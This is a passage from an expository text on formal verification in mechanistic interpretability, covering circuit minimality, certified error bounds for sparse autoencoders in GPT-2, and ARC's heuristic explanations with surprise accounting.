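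The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR. Equal terms cancel, so the output is x2.

| Kind of minimality | What it requires of a working circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v1 |

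Removing any single component from the locally minimal circuit changes the output, but removing v2 and v3 together does not. The circuit containing only v1 and the circuit containing v2 and v4 both pass the subset test, even though they share no components. So even this fairly strong form of minimality doesn't identify one set of components as responsible for the output.

The example also shows that enlarging a working circuit can break it, since v1 works alone but v1 with v2 does not. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore get stuck. Hadad and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if three conditions hold: the circuit meets both guarantees, the region for replacements includes the region for inputs, and any activations that can occur separately in different parts of the network can also occur together. The last condition is demanding and fails even in the two-neuron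 XOR network, where h1 can be 1 and h2 can be 0, but never on the same input.

When adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, the method can also support a claim about a single neuron. Hadad and colleagues search for blocking sets, small groups of components from which every working circuit must include at least one. If a blocking set consists of a single neuron, every working circuit must include that neuron. This proves that the neuron is necessary for matching the network within the stated region and tolerance, but not what the neuron does.

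### How far a replacement network can stray

Those methods work on the network's own components. A proof about the features of an SAE or transcoder also needs a bound on the substitute's error before it applies to the original model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate certified limits on this error. For a transcoder TC that replaces a feed-forward layer FF, they look for a small δ such that

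$$\text{for all } x \in X:\quad \max_i\,|\text{FF}(x)_i - \text{TC}(x)_i| \le \delta$$

For an SAE, x takes the place of FF(x).

The set X is meant to contain every input the layer could receive if someone replaced words in a sentence with synonyms. Verifiers can't yet follow all these variants through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff build X at each layer from the values that sampled variants produce there. The certificate covers every point in X, but there is no proof that every reworded sentence leads to a point in X.

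In GPT-2, the certified limit on the SAE's error at layer 1 was below 1 for each coordinate, and later layers had larger limits. Ladner and Althoff also searched for inputs that produce large errors. The errors they found grew in later layers too, so the trend isn't only a result of loose bounds.

Even a modest δ may not be enough to transfer a proof. Suppose a later component reads the stream with weights u. If the SAE's reconstruction x̂ differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate, then

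$$|u \cdot x - u \cdot \hat{x}| \le \delta \sum_i |u_i|$$

The stream has 768 coordinates in this model. If every weight had size 0.05 and δ were 1, the reading could change by up to 38.4. A claim about what that component does would need a margin larger than this to also hold in the original model.

Ladner and Althoff trained an SAE at layer 6 to keep the whole range of possible errors small, which reduced its certified limit by about 90%. Even so, the proof could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 features most active on the original sentence would stay in the top 20 across the set of variants. This is a minimum, so more may stay there in practice.

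Ordinary rewording can also change the top features substantially. With GPT-2's original SAEs, replacing one word with a synonym left the equivalent of about eight or nine of the top 20 features in common at the worst layer. Rephrasing the whole sentence left about two. In one case, a synonym switched the top features from the laboratory sense of "culture" to the workplace sense. Some of these changes may reflect real changes in the model, since GPT-2's predicted next word also changed for 21% of the one-word replacements.

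None of this assigns a function to one of the model's own neurons. The features are part of the substitute, and a certificate could show that the substitute is a close copy of the model without testing whether the features' labels are correct.

### The neuron that might cancel another

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, doubts that provable guarantees can work for large networks in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) explains why using two curve-detecting neurons in an image network, an early one that feeds into a later one. The weights between them suggest that the early neuron activates the later one, but a proof would have to rule out an "anti-early curve detector", another neuron that cancels the early neuron's signal.

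Many neurons could also cancel it together. Let the later neuron compute

$$\text{late} = \text{ReLU}(e + r)$$

where e is the early neuron's contribution and r is the sum of all the others. Suppose that e is 10 and that r is the sum of 1,000 contributions, each between −0.1 and 0.1. In the worst case, r is −100 and the later neuron stays off. If the contributions vary independently around zero, r has a standard deviation of at most about 3.2, so a value below −10 would be very rare. Someone who knows only the individual ranges can't prove that the later neuron activates, even if it does so on almost every input.

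Closing this gap requires proving that the 1,000 contributions do not line up, which means proving an absence of structure. ARC points out that mathematicians find such proofs hard too. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives 1/10 as a best guess.

ARC proposes to reason about networks in the same way. A heuristic explanation estimates the result by assuming that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. If someone later finds a cancelling neuron, the estimate changes. For the models that output the largest number, ARC reports that a heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds.

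It measures the quality of such an explanation in bits, adding the bits needed to state the explanation to the surprise that remains once we accept it. One example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that outputs "true" in all 256 cases. If each output were a coin flip, this would amount to 256 bits of surprise. The final gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit and reduces the total to

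$$1 + 256 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.75} \approx 107 \text{ bits}$$

A better explanation is that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other half, so one half must output true. Stating the matching pattern of gates takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise, and here the explanation is also a proof. Counting bits this way could help to choose between descriptions of a neuron, because a longer description would have to remove more bits of surprise than it adds in length.

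ARC considers it reasonable to assume that there is no cancelling neuron until someone finds one, but this default assumption is the weak point. As an earlier section described, components of language models often oppose one another, and an estimate that ignored these effects could be badly wrong. The estimate would improve once researchers pointed them out, but its reliability would depend on how thoroughly they had looked.

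### What a bounded proof can rule out

ARC's objection is strongest against guarantees for every input to a large network. In a limited region, a proof doesn't need to establish an absence of structure. It only needs to show that whatever structure exists is too weak to matter there. Suppose that, for every input in a region X, the early neuron contributes at least 10 and each of the other 1,000 contributions lies between −0.005 and 0.005. Then r is never below −5, and

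$$\text{for all } x \in X:\quad \text{late}(x) \ge 5$$

This rules out every cancelling neuron within X, including those nobody has thought of. It also gives the early neuron a provable role, because its contribution is enough to activate the later neuron whatever values the other neurons take within their ranges. Hadad and colleagues' second guarantee does much the same for circuits, since no values that the other components can take in the region move the output beyond the tolerance. A heuristic estimate can't offer either guarantee, because it allows exceptions.

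Such a proof may cover very little, though. Geng and colleagues compared their activation patterns with standard regions around known digit images, in which each pixel could change by at most 0.2, the upper limit of what verifiers could handle. These regions contained none of the MNIST test images, so even an exact guarantee about the regions would not apply to any of those new pictures.

Ladner and Althoff propose to extend local proofs by chaining them. This would mean verifying each block of a language model over its own range of inputs, then checking that the block's possible outputs all fall within the range verified for the next block. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the range they could verify was about five times too small for this to work.
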